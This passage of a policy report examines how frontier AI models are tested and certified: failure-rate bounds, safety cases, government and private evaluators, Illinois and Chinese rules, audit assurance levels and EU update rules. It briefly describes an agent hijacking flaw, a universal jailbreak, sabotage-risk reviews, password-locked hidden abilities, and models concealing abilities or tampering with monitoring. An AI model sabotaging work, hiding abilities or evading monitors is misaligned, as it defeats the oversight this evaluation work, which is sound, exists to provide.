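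In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores from one index to another and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. They also give regulators little reason to relax, because a hacker, unlike an employer, can pick targets that suit the model and ignore its failures.

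Evaluators with better access still have to use judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, but Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluded from the public version of METR's report that the company had already crossed it.

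### What a clean record can show

Even with perfect elicitation and scoring, a limited number of trials can only put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose a model with its safeguards on gives dangerous help with probability p each time someone asks for it. The chance of n safe answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5 percent when np is about 3, so if an evaluator sees no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

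| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The last row is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, counted in flight hours.

Computers can run trials much faster than aircraft can log flight hours. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could write three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each with about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the computation used to train it. Someone would then have to grade the answers. Kelly and colleagues used a model as the grader, and a later check suggested that it might have wrongly marked about 0.3 percent of all answers as failures. At that rate, an evaluator would have nine million false alarms to review.

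The trials also have to be independent, but test questions often resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times. Among the 12 leading models, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between results on related questions. With a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 10,000 trials then count as about 917 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 33 in 10,000.

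As with Heron's 3,000 refusals, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, somebody who made 10,000 such requests would still have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why aviation can claim one in a billion

Aircraft makers use fault trees to establish failure rates as low as one in a billion from the failure rates of individual components, which are high enough to measure. To show that a unit fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which takes about four months with 100 units on a test bench. Engineers then look for anything that could disable two supposedly independent units at once, such as a shared power supply.

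Engineers can combine the failure rates of an aircraft system's components into one for the whole system because they know what each component does and how its failure affects the rest. Researchers have begun to work out what individual parts of a neural network do, but nobody can assign each part a failure rate and combine the rates into one for the whole model. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is little help either, because it was designed for code that people write, and a model's abilities come from training.

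A developer can still analyse the system around a model. Suppose that Heron answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests that it should refuse, and that a separate filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets an answer past both. But wording that disguises a request well enough to get past Heron may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter misses half of the answers that Heron wrongly gives, the rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher.

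There is some evidence that models share weaknesses, even when different companies made them. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three in the group accounted for 11 in total. These were puzzles, not attacks on safeguards, but a regulator should want evidence that two models' failures are independent before multiplying their failure rates.

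### Margins, exclusion and safety cases

A regulator can allow for measurement error by applying the stricter requirements before a model reaches the real threshold. Google DeepMind does this with its early-warning line, and Anthropic did it with a sixfold margin that it later dropped.

Suppose a threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, about four working weeks, and developers test their models every six months. At METR's rate of growth, the horizon would lengthen 3.2 times between tests. If the measurement might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the margin has to be a factor of about 7.3, and the stricter requirements would begin at 22 hours. The best public models have already passed that point. Monthly tests would raise the starting point to about 57 hours because the horizon would grow less between tests, but they would not reduce the error in the scale itself. Margins are harder to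 set in biology, where nobody has a unit for how close a model is to giving a novice significant help.

An evaluator can also rule out a danger without measuring it, by picking a step that anyone causing the harm would have to complete and checking whether the model can help with it at all. For example, if a model can't work out which pieces of DNA belong together, even with tools and many attempts, it can't guide a novice through the whole process. The test takes few resources, and its result is clear provided that the step is necessary and the evaluator has elicited the model's full ability.

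These tests can rule out danger but cannot confirm it, because a model that passes may still face many other obstacles to causing harm. That is how Anthropic reached its "zone of ambiguity". Evaluators can test harder obstacles, as Anthropic did when it relied on the poor feasibility of Mythos 5.2's research plans, but each new test usually takes longer and needs rarer experts to grade it.

When neither approach is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. For Heron, the main claim might be that it cannot significantly help a novice to make a known pathogen. To support this claim, Larkfield would have to argue that its testers drew out Heron's full ability, that they scored the results correctly, and that failure on the chosen tasks would stop a real attempt. If the regulator is 90 percent confident in each of these three supporting claims, and they are independent,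 it can be only 73 percent confident that all three are true.

A safety case can't easily support aviation's numbers either, because its argument may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Larkfield's case has a serious flaw, and that a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. That alone makes the risk 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times aviation's one in a billion. To get a lower figure, a regulator would have to look for flaws in the argument rather than ask for more clean trials.

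METR tried part of this method with GPT-5. Besides testing the model, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models became more capable. METR also depended on OpenAI for the answers, and a regulator in the same position would need some way to check what a developer told it.

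## From 2025: who should run the tests

How far anyone can trust a model's rating depends on who runs the tests, who checks them and who pays. Developers, governments and legislators have tried or proposed four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who checks the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | The developer | An evaluator the developer invites | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report |
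| Government testing | A public body | The same body | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Licensed private bodies | A private evaluator | The government that licensed it | California's SB 813 |
| Filing | The developer, or a tester it hires | The regulator | China's registration of AI services |

American proposals draw on several of these at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. An outside assessor faces the same problems of elicitation and scoring as the developer, but has less reason to interpret ambiguous results, which are common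 near a threshold, in the developer's favour.

### Outside review of the developer's tests

Leading developers prefer to test their own models and invite outsiders to supplement that work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes two stages of internal assessment, one for a model's capabilities and one for its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm results at either stage or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when to involve them.

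*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several such reviews. Anthropic asked METR to examine a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed the company's method, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. For another analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, and they commented on early drafts about how far fine-tuning could increase the model's dangerous abilities.

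A reviewer can catch bad reasoning this way at little cost, but is much less likely to notice something the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues list four ways in which an audit can be right about what it examined and wrong about the company:

- The company may have a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research version.
- The settings tested may differ from the ones customers use, or change later.
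- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- A well-protected product may sit on top of poorly protected weights.

Anthropic's 11-month lapse with its contractors shows the first two problems. Anyone who tested the public version of Claude during those months could have found its biological filters working while contractors were using the models without them.

The developer also has a lot of influence over the review itself. Most reviews take place under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and sometimes nobody else learns who the evaluator was.

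### Government testers

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026 and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements cover testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Private evaluators would find that hard to match in fields such as nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

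The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has far more money than CAISI. Brundage and colleagues put its technical staff at more than 100 and its annual funding at £66 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI could afford at most 15 a year if it did nothing else. Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million.

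Neither body is legally entitled to a minimum testing period. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some outside testers only days to run their tests.

The best-documented findings concern safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI, after early access to ChatGPT agent, had found two new security flaws in it. In some circumstances an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse, and some led to engineering changes. Anthropic said that the two bodies' findings included a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests,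 and that it had restructured its safeguards in response. These accounts come from the developers, who had some interest in showing that the partnership worked. But OpenAI's fix within a day is good evidence that a government tester can find something the developer missed.

Neither institute could have blocked the models' release. When the US government suspended a model in June 2026, it acted on another company's report of a jailbreak, not on a systematic evaluation.

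A government tester also depends on the government. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) called it "tiny" and said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The same Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An unpublished finding may still help the developer fix a flaw, but it does not help a customer, a court or another government decide whether to trust a rating.

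Politics has affected the British testers too. In September 2026 the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 11 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request. The institute's expertise and budget stayed the same throughout, but it could do little about the request because it had no legal right to the models.

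Governments can buy some of the expertise they lack. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI published in October to help government agencies judge models. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. A government that uses privately made tests therefore still has to consider who made them.

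### Regulatory markets and Ball's plan

Under the regulatory markets proposed by Hadfield and Clark, the government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target. Officials would need to judge results but would not have to write technical rules for a field that changes every few months.

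This works best when the outcomes are frequent enough to count, as car accidents are. Suppose a strict private regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient one's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the chance that no catastrophe has happened is 99.5 percent for the strict regulator and 95 percent for the lenient one. The government would almost certainly see two clean records, although one regulator had allowed ten times the risk. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

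In 2025 Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a voluntary version in which private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, would certify developers. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over customers' misuse of their models. Scherer's 2016 plan offered less protection, since certified developers would have stayed liable for negligence.

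Readers of Ball's newsletter objected that a private body whose clients are AI developers has a reason to keep its standards low. Ball replied that states would supervise the bodies and could revoke a licence, in which case every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. This gives a careful developer a reason to avoid a careless certifier, but it also makes the penalty hard to use. If one body had certified three of the largest developers, a state could punish it only by exposing all three to lawsuits, even if two had done nothing wrong. Ball accepted that revocation would place a very heavy burden on a state and that the harm would have to be "quite bad" to justify it.

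One reader compared the plan with American mortgage lending, where large government-backed institutions set minimum standards and leave private lenders to judge each borrower. Bad loans can take years to fail, so a careless lender may look sound until the next recession. The reader also thought the system worked worse where the supervisor was short of staff, which suggests that a regime relying on CAISI might work poorly too.

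Another objection was that certification would weaken liability, which gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions. Ball argued that companies tend to ignore risks large enough to bankrupt them, and that courts might do great damage to AI development over smaller harms. The first point is fair for catastrophes, but it does not apply to harms for which a developer would owe a large sum but could still pay it. Ball was willing to compromise. For harms above a certain size, for example, certification might create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

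Ball also explained why insurance could not yet do the same job. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and for advanced AI they have almost none. As a reader pointed out, certifiers lack these records too, but they can issue a certificate without risking money on it.

### From SB 813 to the Illinois audit

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to turn this idea into law. The early version would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill later changed considerably. In June 2026 McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan were amending it to work alongside AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*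 (2026). Their announcement emphasised safety standards for independent assessments.

Later American proposals, including two in Congress, call such bodies independent verification organisations. Sexton writes that these private bodies might be quicker than an agency like CAISI and less exposed to pressure from the White House, but would have more trouble getting classified information. If developers paid them, they could also end up approving models without proper scrutiny.

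Illinois has gone furthest in law, requiring developers to hire an auditor but offering no reward for passing. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

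The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. Developers above both must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

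The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The lead auditor must sign a report that covers the company's internal controls, the auditor's conflicts of interest, and any material departures from the law. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can also ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions.

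The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, in which it sets its own thresholds as in California, and met the Act's other requirements. An Illinois auditor looking at Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel weapons would check whether the company had published the new wording with a justification and then applied it. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the threshold is in the right place or to run any tests. The audit would probably still catch a failure like the contractor lapse, if the company had promised filters for all users in its framework.

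As of December 2026, nobody has carried out an audit under the Act. Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, and the requirements for audits and a framework take effect a year later. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let companies comply with the federal law instead.

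### Filing in China

China reviews AI services before release on a much larger scale, and relies mainly on what the developer submits. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register. The provider files its safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the filing and can try the service itself. It then sends the filing to the national office, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

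The tests come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The provider may run the tests or hire someone else to do so. The 2024 document sets these pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
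| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row stops a provider from passing the others by making a service that refuses almost everything. These pass marks are clearer than any in American or European law on frontier models, and a provider can work out in advance whether it will meet them.

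The Chinese pass marks would be far too loose for a dangerous ability. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, or answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. For the dangerous biology requests in the Heron example, the limit was 1 in 1,000. The Chinese marks suit a different purpose, since nearly all of the 31 risks listed in the standard concern what a service says. The risks fall into five groups and include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices and infringements of people's rights. Under the 2024 document, providers should also pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities and no tiers based on them, so a weak chatbot and a frontier model face the same pass marks.

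So the Chinese system is good evidence that a government can make hundreds of services pass a review before release, but not that it can sort models by capability. The system also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese AI systems before release.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

If a developer can choose its evaluator, it can look for a lenient one. Even without a bribe, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A rule like the one in Illinois, which forbids making payment depend on the result, doesn't remove that incentive. Boeing's certification unit on the 737 MAX was an extreme case, because its members worked for Boeing.

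Charitable funding solves only part of the problem. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can discourage harsh findings. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current landscape unsustainable and considers other sources of funding.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. If all clients paid the same, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 percent and eleven to stay under 10 percent. There are barely that many frontier developers, so a specialist auditor would have to take on other work as well, or the regulator would have to accept a higher limit. Many of the people with the right skills also own shares in the companies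 they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

Random assignment directly addresses the problem of developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators are qualified to test biology and one is lenient. A developer that can choose will get the lenient one every time. With a random draw, its chance of getting the lenient one is 1 in 3 for each model and 1 in 81 for four models in a row.

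The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked some of their readings and later added bonuses for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment combined these changes, it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Emissions are also much easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help a novice.

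The main obstacle for AI is the small number of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI, including about 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Apollo specialises in deception, so assigning it a virology test by draw would waste its skills. A regulator would have to hold a separate draw for each subject, and some subjects may have only one or two evaluators to choose from.

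With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly, and the arrangement wouldn't require a large choice of evaluators. A regulator or industry body could collect a levy and pay the evaluators from it. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost only 0.2 percent of the combined revenue of ten companies that each earned $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in having insurers pay, because insurers lose money if an audit misses a danger. That would work only if insurers were willing to cover the risk, and Ball thought they weren't. Brundage and colleagues recommend research into these options but don't yet endorse any of them.

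A levy does not settle who picks the evaluator. If developers could still choose, lenient evaluators would get most of the money. Pooled funding therefore needs random assignment, or at least a regulator that makes the choice.

Rating the evaluators would show which ones are lenient. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect financial auditors and punish bad work, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. In Europe, the think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators, with grants and competitions to increase their number. An oversight body could test evaluators by giving each one a password-locked model with a known hidden ability and recording which ones found it. It could also repeat a sample of their tests, as *Certified Safe* proposed for the developer's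 own tests. Ratings alone could backfire, because a developer that wanted an easy audit could use a published list to find the evaluator that missed the most.

Of the three remedies, choosing evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund has the strongest evidence. Its weak point is the quality of the evaluators in the draw, which ratings measure. Legislators have so far adopted much weaker rules. Illinois bans financial interests and payment by result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

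### How deep an audit went

Even an honest evaluator may have had only three weeks to test the model, and access to it only over the internet. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the audit rather than the model.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the model, some private documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
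| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

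The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year, given enough investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4, which could support a treaty between rival states, in late 2027. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would sell or carry out these audits, so they have an interest in seeing demand grow. Their description of the limits at each level is still useful to anyone who has to read an audit report.

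An assurance level describes how confident auditors can be in their findings, not whether those findings are good. AAL-3 auditors could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, and AAL-1 auditors could find nothing wrong because they saw so little. A certificate for Kestrel would therefore need both a capability tier and an assurance level. "Low for biology, AAL-1" would mean that a small team found no dangerous ability in a few weeks. "Low for biology, AAL-3" would mean that auditors with access to everything had looked for years and found none.

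The difference matters most when a model is placed in a low tier. If a three-week audit finds that a model can write working cyberattacks, the regulator can move it up a tier at once, because the audit has demonstrated the ability. If the same audit finds nothing, the model may still have an ability that better elicitation would reveal. A regulator could reasonably accept an AAL-1 audit as grounds for stricter conditions and ask for AAL-2 or higher before relaxing them. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also require that the funding come from someone other than the audited company.

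## From 2025: keeping a rating current as models change

An audit describes a model as it was when the auditors examined it. Afterwards, the developer can change the model, users can find abilities the tests missed, and rival models or new defences can change how much harm it could do.

### Why ratings go out of date

Developers know in advance when they will train a released model further, connect it to new tools, let it reason for longer or relax its safeguards, so a regulator can ask for new tests before any of these changes takes effect. Suppose Larkfield gives its coding agent, Kestrel, access to protein-design software. Kestrel's low grade for biology came from tests without that software, so the grade no longer applies.

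Months after release, a user may, without warning, write a better scaffold or find a new jailbreak for a model whose weights have not changed. The developer can find out only by watching how people use the model and by repeating old tests with newer methods.

Changes outside the model can make a rating too strict as well as too lenient. If software companies fix the kinds of flaw that Kestrel exploits, Kestrel is as capable as before but less dangerous. It also becomes less dangerous if a stronger rival is available to anyone, since a criminal would then gain little from stealing Kestrel. In both cases a capability tier should stay the same, while a rating based on risk should fall. EU law mixes the two ideas by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore, in principle, stop qualifying because other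 models had improved.

### How far the frontier moves between reviews

Kinniment and colleagues reported METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate. This gives a simple way to judge a review period, because over t months that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

| Time between reviews | Growth in the frontier time horizon |
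|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | 102 times |

This growth comes from new models replacing old ones. An unmodified model does not improve at that rate, so a six-month-old rating of it may still be right. The table shows how far a developer's newest model could be ahead of the last one a regulator examined.

A review period that works at one pace of progress may not work at another. Cotra estimates that the pace from 2019 to 2025 was a little less than two doublings a year, so an annual review would have allowed slightly less than fourfold growth between reviews, whereas it now allows tenfold growth. A law could set the period in doublings instead of months, but someone would then have to keep measuring the doubling time.

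Naam doubts that the benchmark trend carries over to real work. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. That is a reason to accept somewhat longer gaps between reviews. But a single release can jump well ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Even at today's faster pace, the trend would have predicted growth by a factor of only 1.6, though the estimates are too rough to give the exact size of the jump.

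Developers also release models too often for calendar reviews to keep up. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It scored only one point higher on Artificial Analysis' general index than Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, but took about 40 percent less time per task.

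Full tests of every release would take longer than the gaps between releases. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test a model for most risks. At that rate, testing four models one after another would take 16 weeks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Within weeks of its publication, Neon, a later model in the same family, had replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

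Most releases change little, but small changes add up. On METR's trend, seven weeks of progress lengthens the frontier time horizon by about 36 percent, or about 8 percent per release if spread evenly over four releases. Nine such releases would double the horizon, though none alone would seem to justify a new assessment. Developers should therefore compare each release with the last fully tested model, not its immediate predecessor.

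### What should trigger a new review

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Gradual change, including changes that nobody reported | Anything that happens between dates |
| A set increase in training compute | Further training | New tools, longer reasoning, weaker safeguards, users' discoveries |
| A measured rise in capability | Improvement from any source | Abilities outside the tests |
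| An incident | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Dangers that have not yet caused visible trouble |
| Weaker safeguards | Greater risk from an equally capable model | New abilities, and lapses the developer has not noticed |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines several of these. It is a template for developers, not a statement of what METR thinks would be safe. A developer using it would run quick tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) doubled. If Larkfield started testing Heron at 10^25 operations, it would repeat the tests four times before Heron reached 3 × 10^26. Larkfield would also test after each later phase of training, before giving Heron new tools, before opening it to new teams and before relying on it for important internal work.

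Compute is the easiest of these triggers to check during training, but it is close to useless afterwards because changes such as connecting a model to the internet require no training. A measured rise in capability is the most direct trigger, but measuring it relies on the same tests whose limits make ratings uncertain. Reviews on fixed dates cannot keep up with releases, though they guarantee that somebody checks. For example, a regulator who checked the filters every six months would have caught Anthropic's 11-month lapse with its contractors, because at least one review would have fallen within it.

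The most practical combination is to require tests before any change the developer plans, including changes to safeguards, and also after incidents and on a fixed date to cover everything else.

### How the EU's code updates a rating

The EU's code comes close to this combination. By the time a developer that has signed the code releases a model, it must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Larkfield might write that its case for Heron fails if Heron can operate laboratory equipment, or if someone finds a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. If either happens, Larkfield must update the report. This is the code's most useful rule, because Larkfield has to name these conditions before it has any reason to avoid naming them.

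Other grounds for an update include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new kinds of use, better test methods, and serious incidents or near misses, including an incident with another company's similar model. Anything else that materially undermines the original justification also counts, which could include weaker safeguards, although the listed examples do not mention them.

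If Larkfield plans a change that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers a problem in a model already on sale, it has only "a reasonable amount of time". The deadlines for reporting incidents are much tighter:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, including theft of the weights
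- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

The AI Office could learn within two days that Heron had helped shut down a power grid, but wait much longer to find out whether Larkfield still considered the model safe enough to sell.

A developer's most capable models also need an updated report every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. The second exception suits a company with one release a year, but a company that releases a better model every few weeks could use it to skip every update. The six-month rule may also stop applying to a model once newer ones overtake it, even if many customers still use it.

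#### Similarly safe or safer models

The six-month rule also exempts any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know that model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Developers make the comparison separately for each risk. A small, cheap version of Heron might qualify for biology but not for hacking. Larkfield could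 then skip outside evaluators only for biology.

Requiring a fully assessed reference model should prevent the drift that comes from comparing each release with the one before. The rule is weaker for older models, which can serve as references without having had the full assessment. Quick benchmarks are also a poor way to compare two models that both answer nearly everything correctly. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing work, which is a long time if it lost that status because of a dangerous ability that the newer model probably shares.

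#### Forecasts and monitoring

Samwald and colleagues require each developer to define measurable risk tiers, with at least one above its present models, and to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. This forecast gives a regulator time to prepare tests and the developer time to improve its security. Unlike the checkpoint forecasts in *Certified Safe*, it has no tolerance range beyond which work must stop.

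A forecast of when a model will enter a tier could easily be off by about five months. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March that seemed much too low. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks, so the forecast may have been quite good. Even so, the range from 15 to 40 hours covers about five months of progress at METR's current pace.

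Monitoring after release is meant to find abilities that tests missed. The code's examples include rewards for finding flaws, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and software repositories. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer chooses these evaluators using criteria it has published. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against them if they follow the rules. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can therefore make it public even if the developer would prefer not to change the rating.

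The developer decides whether its rating has changed. The AI Office receives the reports but does not approve them, although the Commission's enforcement powers include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### One certificate for a family of models

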